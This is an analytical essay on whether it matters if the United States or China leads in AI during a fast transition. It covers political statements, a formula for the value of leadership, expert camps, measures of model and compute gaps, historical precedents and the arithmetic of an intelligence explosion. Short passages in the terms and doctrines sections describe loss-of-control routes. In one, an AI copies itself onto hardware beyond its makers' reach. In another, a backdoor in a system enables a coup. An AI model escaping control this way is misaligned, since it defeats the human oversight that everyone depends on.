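# Does it matter which country leads in AI if the transition is fast?

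## The question and the ideas it rests on

Governments, AI companies and their critics disagree about how much it matters which country leads in artificial intelligence (AI). Many people think the leading country will shape the coming century. Others argue that a fast transition, in which AI transforms the world within months or a few years, would soon make the leader's nationality unimportant. The United States and China are the usual examples because their companies build the most capable systems. The answer matters just as much to people in countries that have no chance of leading.

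In September 2026, members of the US government argued for US leadership in AI in absolute terms. On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China "were to pull away from us on AI, then nothing else would matter", and indicated that even the large US defence budget would then fail to protect the country. His remarks seemed aimed at Americans who object to data centres near their homes, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. Four days later, Dario Amodei, who heads the leading AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). When reporters asked President Donald Trump about such calls on 13 September, he said the United States led China and should stay ahead "because whoever wins AI, wins", according to KNBA's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He also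 suggested that winning would help with the dangers of AI, according to WSVN's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*.

Neither man explained what winning consists of. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had come closer in March, when he said that the nation at the forefront of AI would become the leading military power (National Herald, *Donald Trump touts AI lead, hits China and Europe on energy*). Some Chinese commentators also see the stakes this way. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said in a speech that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance" (NDTV Profit, *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*).

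Critics objected on several grounds. Nate Soares, in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, wrote that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth dies. If so, it hardly matters which country builds it. Elgan (2026), in *Let’s compete with China on AI social impact*, replied to Trump and Bessent that advances in AI spread around the world wherever they begin, through open publication, hiring, theft and "distillation" (training one model on the answers of another). Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asked what the lead is in, how large it is and how long it will last. He also asked why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, alliances and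 everything else.

### The two arguments

The case for leadership has four premises:

1. AI will transform economies, science and military power.
2. A country that is ahead when this happens will stay ahead.
3. The leader can turn its advantage into lasting influence over the rest of the world.
4. Countries differ in what they would do with that influence.

If all four hold, it matters a great deal who leads. The case that borders will not matter runs as follows:

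1. The transition will be fast.
2. Afterwards, at least one of these will be true: AI is out of human control; or humans are in control but states no longer make the decisions; or the result is much the same whichever country began it.

The leadership case fails if any one of its premises is false. Being first matters little if rivals catch up before the lead has any effect, or if every plausible leader would use its influence in the same way. The opposing case holds in any future where one of its three outcomes occurs, but together those outcomes must cover nearly all the likely futures. Someone who sees a 30 per cent chance that humans keep control, governments still decide and the leader's choices shape the result accepts much of the leadership case.

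A fast transition supports arguments on both sides. It gives the follower less time to catch up before the outcome is settled, so a lead of a few months could matter more. It also gives engineers less time to make AI controllable and governments less time to react. Elgan's argument from diffusion, the spread of a technology from the leader to others, suits a slow transition better, since copying a model or hiring away the engineers who built it takes time. Elgan also wants the United States to stem the flow of its AI to other countries. That advice makes sense only if policy can slow diffusion, in which case a lead could last longer than his diffusion argument implies.

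In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) compare how officials and internet users in both countries talked about the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and conclude that "who is winning?" is the wrong question. People use talk of a race to justify spending and export restrictions, then cite both as proof of the race. This is a good reason to distrust official statements about who is ahead. It does not settle whether being ahead would matter, because one country could still win a race that began as rhetoric.

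### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. The White House now uses "superintelligence" more loosely, to mean AI in general, and it has that meaning in the US–China dialogue that Bessent described in November 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). The arguments about lasting power and loss of control concern superintelligence in the stricter sense.

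An intelligence explosion is a rapid run of progress in which AI does the research that produces better AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how this is supposed to work. While people do the research, their number and ability limit its pace. Once AI systems do most of it, each improvement in AI also makes the researchers better. Shortages of chips and electricity could still hold progress back, though AI might ease them by designing better chips and speeding up their production. The idea is no longer wholly conjecture, since Amodei reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. But an explosion in AI research may not make the transition fast in the wider world, because that also depends on how quickly people can build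 factories, run trials and change laws.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend. The definition doesn't specify whose aims those are or whether they are good, so a perfectly aligned system could serve a dictator. Loss of control means that AI systems, rather than any human group, determine what happens. It can happen gradually. Amadori and colleagues describe one route in which an AI copies itself onto hardware its makers cannot reach, and another in which companies and armies hand over one decision after another because rivals that do so are faster.

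The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for a technological or other advantage large enough to allow complete world domination. A country can be much more powerful than others without being able to dictate to them. Mateusz, a researcher writing for the think tank Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to impose the governments it wanted. None of those wars, however, involved a gap like the one between having superintelligence and not having it. Leading in AI could also matter without domination. Anthropic, in a paper on AI leadership in 2028, argues that democracies must lead because the leaders can shape the rules and norms for AI. The analyst Lizzi Lee, quoted in MyJoyOnline's *AI superpower ambitions take centre stage as Trump and Xi meet*,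 thinks China could gain influence without leading in models, by making capable AI cheap, open and ubiquitous.

Mateusz also separates four claims that advocates of a race tend to treat as one: that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States could get such AI soon enough to justify the investment, that an American advantage would be good, and that trying for it remains the best policy even after rivals react. A person can accept that leadership would matter enormously and still reject the race, for instance because they think it would provoke China into a similar programme or a pre-emptive strike.

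### A formula for ordering the arguments

Most of the disagreement is about how probable and how large certain things are. A short formula keeps them apart:

value of changing who leads ≈ c × k × s × d + Δc × V

- c is the chance that humans keep control of AI.
- k is the chance, if they do, that a lead becomes lasting influence.
- s is the chance that a state wields this influence, and not a company or a small group.
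- d is the difference in value between the outcomes that the rival leaders would bring about.
- Δc is the difference that the choice of leader makes to c.
- V is what is lost if humans lose control.

This is a device for ordering the arguments, not a published model. Suppose that either country A or country B will lead. Let U be the value of a future in which humans keep control, and L the value of one in which they do not. If A leads, the expected value is c<sub>A</sub>U<sub>A</sub> + (1 − c<sub>A</sub>)L, and the same formula holds for B. Subtracting B's expected value from A's gives the average c times (U<sub>A</sub> − U<sub>B</sub>), plus (c<sub>A</sub> − c<sub>B</sub>) times V, where V is the amount by which the average U exceeds L. If the leader's identity affects a human-controlled future only when the lead lasts and a state wields the resulting power, then U<sub>A</sub> − U<sub>B</sub>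 equals k × s × d. This step is a simplification, since an American company might govern differently from a Chinese one even if neither government were involved.

The influence term, c × k × s × d, covers what Trump and Bessent seem to have in mind. The control term, Δc × V, covers the possibility that one country would be more careful than the other, or would have more time to be careful. The control term can be large even when the influence term is zero. As an example with invented numbers, if c is 0.8, k is 0.25, s is 0.5 and d is 10, the influence term is 1. If V is 100, a difference of only two percentage points in the chance of keeping control makes the control term 2. If leads never turn into lasting influence, k is zero and the influence term disappears, but the control term is still 2. Which state is ahead can therefore matter even if no state will end up in charge.

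But someone who thinks one country's rule would be a catastrophe in its own right will set d at 60 or 80 instead of 10, and the influence term will then dominate. The size and even the sign of d depend on whose standpoint one takes. An American and a Chinese official will rarely agree on it, and a Brazilian or a Kenyan may see less difference than either does. V varies much less with nationality, because extinction or permanent subjugation would harm people everywhere.

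The terms can also favor different countries, if the country whose values one prefers is also the more reckless developer. The formula compares leaders rather than policies, so it leaves out the harm done by trying to get ahead. Mateusz quotes a critic who calls the contest a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one crosses the finish line. In the formula's terms, racing lowers c for both countries, and that loss could exceed any gain from a change of leader.

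### Three camps

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion about the future of AI into three doctrines. They work at ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on superintelligence, and at the AI company Conjecture, and their paper ends by calling for international coordination, so they take a side in the dispute. But they document each doctrine with quotations from its adherents.

Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. They think automated research turns even a small lead into one that no rival can close. The leader would then use its AI to develop new weapons, and defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence, and could stop all other AI programmes by force or threat. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, is the clearest example. Adherents put k close to one. They also put c high, because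 they assume that the operators of a superintelligence can keep it under control. Amadori and colleagues see a problem with s, because whoever operates the system could escape the control of courts and voters. An engineer who had hidden a backdoor in it might carry out a coup, and the government could lose power even though its country had won the race.

Adherents of the extinction doctrine largely agree about the pace of progress, but expect companies to build superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment. That puts c near zero, so the influence term vanishes. The control term vanishes too if c is near zero under every possible leader, which is roughly Soares's position. Not all pessimists are this certain. Amadori and colleagues collect estimates of the risk that run from zero, for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to more than 95 per cent, for Soares's co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky,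 with the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at about 50. At 50 per cent, one leader could do much better than another, so a person with Hinton's estimate may have strong reasons, unrelated to national power, to care who leads.

The replacement doctrine is the broadest of the three. Its adherents expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the basic rules of economics and geopolitics. They deny that one actor will use AI to seize control of all the others, or that separate sovereign states will stop mattering. That makes c and s high and k low, and a national lead in AI matters in the way a lead in any major industry does. Most of them also expect slow progress, so they reject the question's condition that the transition is fast instead of answering the question. The acceleration that Amodei describes counts against their expectation of slow progress, but not against their view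 that states will survive.

None of these camps holds that the result will be much the same whoever begins it. Many experts fit more than one camp. Amadori and colleagues cite Amodei under all three doctrines: for his hope that democracies can turn superiority in AI into a durable advantage, his estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of civilisation-scale catastrophe, and his vision of a future in which AI cures diseases within a recognisable economic order. *We Must Pace the Frontier* combines the first two. In it, Amodei lists loss of control among the serious risks and wants developers to slow down, but argues that coordinated slowing need not sacrifice the American lead. This amounts to treating both the influence term and the control term as large, and it works only if the leader is far enough ahead to give up some of its margin for safety.

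## What a national lead in AI is, and what earlier technological leads achieved

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would make the United States comfortable with slowing down, and found no one with a clear answer. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people conflate different kinds of lead. A country can lead in research and the people who do it, in the quality of its best models, in compute, or in how widely its economy and armed forces use AI. The United States is far ahead in compute and several months ahead in models. Which country leads in research and in use depends on what you count.

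### Research and talent

China publishes more AI research than any other country. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, as summarised by The Next Web (2026), it produced 23.2 per cent of the world's AI publications and 69.7 per cent of AI patent filings. Such counts give a trivial patent the same weight as a breakthrough. They also exclude research that companies keep secret, which probably includes much of the most valuable work on building leading models.

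More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Many of them then went to the United States, where people of Chinese origin made up 35.7 per cent of the top AI researchers in 2025. Qian cites research on 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, of whom 87 were still at US institutions six years later. But the movement of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, as The Next Web reported from the Stanford survey. The United States may be keeping the researchers it has while attracting far fewer new ones. In that case, its lead in talent would shrink over a decade or more and would hardly change during a fast transition.

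These figures also don't show how much talent a country needs. At the end of 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic, yet its models were among China's best. The number of human researchers will be an even weaker measure of a country's strength as AI takes over more of their work.

### Models

The research group Epoch AI provides the most direct comparison between countries by combining many tests into a single index of capability. From 2023 until at least December 2025, every model at the top of that index came from the United States. Chinese models reached the same scores seven months later on average, with a range of four to 14 months. 80,000 Hours gives a more recent figure of six and a half months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the gap could grow to nine months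 because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. Companies in other countries also trail. Mistral Medium 3, a French model from May 2025, scored 134.9 on Epoch's index, roughly level with an Anthropic model from the previous October.

Some widely quoted figures make the gap look much smaller. The Stanford survey put it at 2.7 per cent in March 2026, and Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a record low of 3 per cent in October, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Both percentages are hard to interpret. The Stanford figure compares scores of 1,503 and 1,464 from Arena, a site where people choose between the answers of two models. The zero point on Arena's scale is arbitrary, so a percentage difference between two scores means little. The 39-point gap implies that people would prefer the American model's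 answer about 56 per cent of the time. That is a small advantage, but it measures what users like in ordinary exchanges, few of which need the full ability of either model.

Bloomberg's figure compares an American model's score of 83.4 on a test called LiveBench with a DeepSeek model's 81.1. As scores approach 100, the difference between them has to shrink, even if one model is still clearly better at the hardest problems. The DeepSeek model lost about 14 per cent more marks than the American one. Only three of the top 15 models on the test were Chinese.

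Harder and more specialised tests tend to show wider gaps. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was only 95 days behind the American leaders on a general index when it came out. But when British and American government institutes tested how well it could carry out cyberattacks in July 2026, it scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top US models (Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026)). One part of the assessment measured whether a model could turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)).

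#### Why the open-weight gap is a different measure

The 95-day figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which compares the best closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each major open-weight release, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when the model came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Such estimates may therefore differ by a few weeks only because they were made on different dates.

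Other measurements put the gap at four to ten months. Epoch AI's estimate was four months for general ability in May 2026 and six to seven months for cyber ability in October (*Open-weight models*). Earlier in the year, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a cyber gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap also depends on the test. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* gives four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably a better guide to how the models perform on unfamiliar work.

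The open-weight gap depends heavily on which companies choose to publish their models' weights, so it can misstate how far China is behind the United States. Commentators often use it for that purpose because the best open-weight models are Chinese. But some Chinese companies keep their strongest models closed. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max in November 2026 only through its own servers, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). China's best model may therefore be better than its best open-weight model. American companies also publish weights, and by Raschka's measure the best of their open-weight models, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leading closed models, which are also American.

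It is a better measure of how far behind everyone else is, since a company in Brazil or Kenya can download Kimi as easily as one in Shanghai. Running it is harder. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and its recommended set-up needs 64 or more specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Models small enough to run on a single server score much lower.

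All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In a fast transition driven by automated research, the most important models could be the ones companies use internally, which outsiders know least about.

### Compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72 per cent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including chips that China makes itself, a ratio of about seven to one. 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at roughly 16 to one. Part of the difference may come from counting owners instead of locations. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that, at the end of 2025, five American companies owned 71 per cent of the computing power of the leading AI chips and all Chinese companies together owned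 just over 5 per cent, a ratio of about 14 to one.

Both methods probably miss some of the computing power that Chinese developers can use. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate leaves out data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese customers, which US rules generally allow. The American total includes chips that serve customers all over the world, so no single developer can train a model on anything close to 72 per cent of the supply.

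China is unlikely to close the gap soon by making its own chips. Epoch expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. China's electricity supply is about twice as large as that of the United States, but Qian says that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that spare power is of little use without advanced chips.

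The American lead in models is surprisingly small given the size of the lead in compute. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with an estimated 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, about a sixteenth of Epoch's speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5. The Chinese model came out three months after GPT-5 and scored 145 to GPT-5's 150. Chinese engineers have been inventive with limited hardware and have learned from American models. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and its partners in a joint investigation concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from those models. If they are right, the seven-month lead measures how quickly China can follow American advances, and China could take much longer to make the same advances alone.

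Compute also determines how many copies of a trained model a country can run. Two countries with equally good models could therefore differ tenfold in how much AI labour they have. Tests of individual models do not measure this difference, which would matter greatly once AI systems did most research.

### Use in the economy and the armed forces

Chinese models are popular partly because they are cheap. In August 2026 eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects software developers to hundreds of models, were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese, according to Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models. But closed-model companies took 96 per cent of the revenue from models on the same marketplace between May and September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of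 what OpenAI and Anthropic do. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week.

OpenRouter's data covers only developers who choose to use it, and the volume of text a model processes is a poor measure of the value of the work. Revenue can understate that value, because a free model that saves a factory a great deal of money may earn its developer nothing. The House committee found that companies across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, but that much of this use is hard to track. It is also unclear which country gains from it. An American company that cuts its costs with a Chinese model adds to American output, while the Chinese developer may gain little except influence over what people build. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, suggests that the American strategy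 of having the best models could be losing ground to cheaper open-weight models from China.

Data on whole economies are even weaker. China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, which suggests that its factories could use capable AI for physical work sooner, but industrial robots don't necessarily use advanced AI. There is no good public measure for armed forces, because governments conceal much of what they do, and purchases or announced programmes don't show whether soldiers rely on a system in combat.

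### Leadership in science at large

China was gaining ground in science well before AI could do much research. In *China's Rising Leadership in Global Science*, Renli Wu, Christopher Esposito and James Evans used almost six million papers and a statistical model to identify who leads international scientific teams. They projected that joint US-China teams would have equal numbers of Chinese and American leaders by 2027 or 2028. Much of this reflects the number of Chinese participants, and after adjusting for that, they projected parity only after 2087. Their data end in 2023, so they show that a country could rise in science while trailing in AI models, but not whether it still can.

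AI could now link the two kinds of leadership. If an AI system can produce good hypotheses, proofs and designs, the country with the best systems and the most chips to run them can do more science. The effect should appear first in mathematics, software and other fields where most of the work is reasoning or calculation. Researchers still have to test new drugs in patients and new materials in laboratories, so a country with many skilled technicians and well-equipped laboratories keeps an advantage in those fields.

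However, Anthropic and its rivals sell access to their models abroad, and as long as they do, a laboratory in Germany or Japan can benefit almost as soon as one in California. Leadership in AI is much more closely tied to leadership in science if companies or governments restrict access. Anthropic already restricts Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of its top model with fewer safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, to organisations that pass its checks and some business customers, according to TecAdmin. A government could use similar checks to favour domestic users.

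### Britain in the Industrial Revolution

Britain's industrial lead offers some evidence about what technological leaders gain. From the 1760s British inventors mechanised cotton spinning and greatly improved the steam engine, and Britain remained the world's leading industrial power until the United States overtook it near the end of the nineteenth century. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimated that British output grew by only about one to two per cent a year between 1780 and 1830, a rate that transformed the country over generations.

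Britain tried to keep its methods at home. Parliament banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English cotton mill, sailed to America anyway in 1789 and had spinning machines running in Rhode Island the following year. Even so, other countries took decades to build a comparable industry, because they also needed coal, capital, transport and people who could make and repair the machines.

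Britain's industrial lead gave it power over countries that had not industrialised. In the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, its iron steamship *Nemesis* fought its way up Chinese rivers where sailing ships struggled, and Britain took Hong Kong and forced China to open five ports to trade. Britain's share of world output also rose for decades. But Britain had begun conquering India before it had factories, and it lost its American colonies in 1783, when factories were already spreading. It never used its advantage to stop Germany or the United States from industrialising, and British investors helped pay for American railways.

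### Electricity and cars

No single country invented electric power. Alessandro Volta built the first battery in Italy, Michael Faraday discovered how to generate current with a magnet in Britain, and engineers in Germany, France and elsewhere developed practical generators. Thomas Edison opened power stations in London and New York in 1882. The United States and Germany then built up large electrical industries, while Britain lagged behind despite Faraday's early discovery.

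Even in the United States, the gains from electricity came slowly. The economist Paul David found in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories at the turn of the century. Owners at first replaced a steam engine with a large motor and left the rest of the factory as it was. Productivity rose sharply only in the 1920s, after they had given each machine its own motor and rearranged their factories around the flow of work.

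Cars followed a similar pattern. Karl Benz patented his motor car in Germany in 1886, and France was the largest producer around 1900. American companies then learned to make cars in huge numbers from standard parts. In 1913, the year Henry Ford introduced the moving assembly line for his Model T, the United States made about four-fifths of the world's cars. It had a large and fairly prosperous population to buy them and engineers who already knew how to make interchangeable parts for guns and sewing machines.

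### Ding's theory of diffusion

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from cases like these that a general-purpose technology shifts economic power towards the country that spreads it most widely, whether or not that country invented it. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, keep improving, are used throughout the economy and lead to further inventions in the industries that adopt them.

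Ding contrasts this with an older view, in which a country rises by dominating a new industry, such as cotton or cars, while it is young and growing fast. In that view, the leader's gains come early, mainly from innovation, and are concentrated in a few sectors. Ding expects the largest gains to arrive decades after the first breakthrough and to be spread across many sectors. He thinks a country most needs a large supply of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to local uses, and institutions that train them and link them to researchers.

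Ding tests the theory on three industrial revolutions. In the first, France rivalled or surpassed Britain in science and formal technical education, but Britain had more practical mechanics who could adapt iron machinery to different trades. In the second, Germany led in chemicals and in much of science, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American mechanical engineers spread from one industry to the next. In the third, Japan had taken the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips by the 1980s, and many observers expected it to overtake the United States, but it didn't. Ding's explanation is that American companies in many sectors adopted computers faster, helped by universities that trained far more software engineers.

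The Japanese case is especially useful because the older view seems to predict the wrong outcome. But there are only three cases, and each has other possible explanations. The United States had more land, people and natural resources than Britain, and Japan suffered a financial crash in the early 1990s. Ding's theory is also meant to explain long-run economic leadership, so we can't use it to judge whether a country could win a war with a technology its rivals lacked for a year.

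If the theory is applied to AI, the seven-month gap in models seems unimportant, while the lack of good data on use seems a serious problem. China's cheap models do not necessarily give it the advantage. Ding has argued that China is much better at producing innovations than at spreading them through its economy, and that analysts overrate China when they count its papers and patents. China's rapid installation of robots is some evidence against him, at least in manufacturing.

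### The American nuclear monopoly

The atomic bomb is closer to what advocates of a race have in mind, since it gave one country a weapon no other had. Here too the inventor and the first user were different. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and scientists working in Britain showed in 1940 that a bomb was feasible, but the United States had the money and industry to build one. It tested a bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped two on Japan the following month. The Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted a little over four years.

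American officials had expected their monopoly on the atomic bomb to last longer. Weeks after the first Soviet test, Central Intelligence Agency analysts who had not yet learned of it still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American project, had passed detailed designs to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that without espionage the Soviet Union would have succeeded in 1951 or 1952. On that estimate, spies cut the American monopoly from six or seven years to four. They could not supply uranium, and a shortage of it slowed the Soviet programme.

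The United States never used the bomb in war after Japan's surrender, and it gained less from its monopoly than one might expect. In 1946 it proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused, tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, and blockaded West Berlin in June 1948. As a warning, President Harry Truman sent Britain bombers of the type that had attacked Hiroshima, though these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. He broke the blockade by flying in food and coal. But the bomb probably helped deter a Soviet attack on Western Europe, and it made American promises to defend the region more credible when most American soldiers had gone home.

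A few people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war while the monopoly lasted. Truman's government rejected such ideas partly on moral and political grounds, but it also lacked the means. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that the United States had nine bombs in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948, none of them assembled. In May 1949 a committee of American officers examined a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They expected the attack to kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender. Even with its monopoly, the United States fell well short of a decisive strategic advantage.

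### Why a fast transition could be different

These cases count against the belief that whoever invents a technology first will dominate. They count less against the argument that leadership matters in a fast transition, because the reasons earlier leads achieved so little may not apply to AI.

Ding's theory depends on a shortage of engineers who can adapt a new technology to each industry. AI that could do engineers' work would ease that shortage, and a country with ten times the compute could run ten times as many AI engineers. Rebuilding factories would still take time. But much of the economy is office work and software, and the forty years electricity needed are a poor guide to how long AI would take there.

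In Ding's cases, rivals could also buy technologies they had not invented, such as generators and machine tools. An American manufacturer gained nothing by withholding its best lathe from sale, but a company whose AI can improve AI may do better by keeping its best system for its own research. Rivals would then be copying older products while the leader developed newer ones.

Once a company has trained an AI model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow within hours. If those copies speed up research, a lead could grow during the months when the follower is trying to catch up. Atomic bombs, by contrast, could not design better bombs or build more of themselves. The American stockpile grew slowly because plutonium was scarce, and the bomb the Soviet Union had to match in 1949 was much the same as the bomb of 1945.

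AI differs from earlier technologies in one way that helps followers, which is that a thief can copy a model's parameters in full. Slater had to rebuild his machines from memory, and Fuchs's designs were useless without uranium. Open-weight models already reach other countries within months, far faster than cotton mills or power stations did. A thief would still need chips to run a stolen model at scale, so a lead in compute is harder to take than a lead in models.

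The precedents also provide no evidence about loss of control. Steam engines and bombs could kill their operators, but they did not pursue aims of their own, so no country has won a technological race and then lost control to the technology.

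## How the speed of the transition changes what a lead is worth

Britain could have gained very little from being seven months ahead in cotton spinning. The United States is about seven months ahead of China in AI models, and how much it can gain from that lead depends on how much AI improves in that time.

### How AI research could speed itself up

Researchers improve AI models in a cycle. They think of a change to a model's design or training, write the code, test it on a small scale and study the results. If the change works, they use it in the next large model. AI systems already do much of the coding and some of the other steps. Once they can do the whole cycle, each better model is also better at AI research, so the next model arrives sooner.

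In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate how fast this new workforce could grow. The computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5 times a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would allow the number of AI workers to grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent. If AI and people each contributed one unit of research effort at the start of a year, by the end AI would contribute 25 units and people 1.04, a 13-fold rise in the total. They expect this to bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade, though with less acceleration in fields where experiments are slow or expensive.

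Thirteen times the effort would produce less than 13 times the progress, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips and can improve only its software. Let r be the number of times the software's efficiency doubles each time the total research done doubles. If r is above one, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last, because better software adds research labour faster than the problems get harder. If r is below one, each doubling takes longer than the last and the explosion gradually stops.

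Past progress may be a misleading guide to r. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses techniques that substantially improve efficiency only in large training runs. In his invented example, a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10<sup>20</sup> operations and by a factor of four in a run of 10<sup>25</sup>. Such gains would stop if computing power stopped growing. Davidson thinks the problem is small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and computing power doesn't grow much in that time. But he is guessing how they measure it, and he asks them to publish the data.

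AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and some experiments take a long time no matter how clever the researcher is. Suppose thinking and coding take up 90 per cent of a project and waiting for experiments takes up the other 10 per cent. AI that does the thinking and coding 100 times faster would make the whole project only about nine times faster.

Hardware will probably become a tighter limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected that, before meeting constraints such as electricity supply, the largest training runs would grow another 10,000 times and algorithms would become 1,000 times more efficient. Spread over a decade, these gains together come to about fivefold a year, compared with more than tenfold before. A fast transition therefore depends on AI research making up for slower growth in hardware. Factories, power stations and clinical trials would take longer still to speed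 up.

### What a three-month lead would be worth

As an illustration, suppose a follower is three months behind when the leader's AI becomes good enough to take over its research, and the leader's progress then jumps to 10 times today's pace. In the three months the follower needs to reach the same point, the leader makes as much progress as it would in 30 months at today's pace, so its lead grows to 2.5 years. At 100 times today's pace, the lead would grow to 25 years.

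But then the follower speeds up too. Suppose each developer's acceleration lasts a year before progress levels off. The table shows each developer's position in years of ordinary progress, counted from the point where the leader's acceleration began.

| Months since then | Leader (10 times) | Follower (10 times) | Gap (10 times) | Gap (100 times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
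| 3 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 12 | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 15 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The lead time is three months throughout. The gap in ability becomes very large, stays large for most of a year and then disappears.

How long the leader has to exploit its advantage depends on what it wants to do. It has sole use of any particular invention, such as a new way to break into computers, for only three months. If it just needs to be well ahead, it has about a year, because it has already surpassed whatever the follower achieves. By month 15 the advantage is gone, unless the leader has used it to gain something more durable, such as factories, allies or power over its rival's AI programme.

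A fast transition leaves governments little time. At 10 times the pace, the four-year American atomic monopoly would have lasted five months, and at 100 times about two weeks. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century's events happening 10 times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum from the Soviet leader. AI advisers might help governments think faster, but people would still have to agree on laws and alliances. A company or small group that needs nobody's permission could act sooner. Speed may therefore raise k, the chance that a lead becomes lasting influence, while lowering s, the chance that a state is the one to wield it.

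The table also assumes that both developers accelerate equally. A follower with fewer chips might reach only five times today's pace. It would then need 24 months to make ten years of progress and would finish 15 months after the leader instead of three. When the leader levelled off, the follower would be more than six years of ordinary progress behind. America's large advantage in compute could therefore matter more in a fast transition than its small advantage in models.

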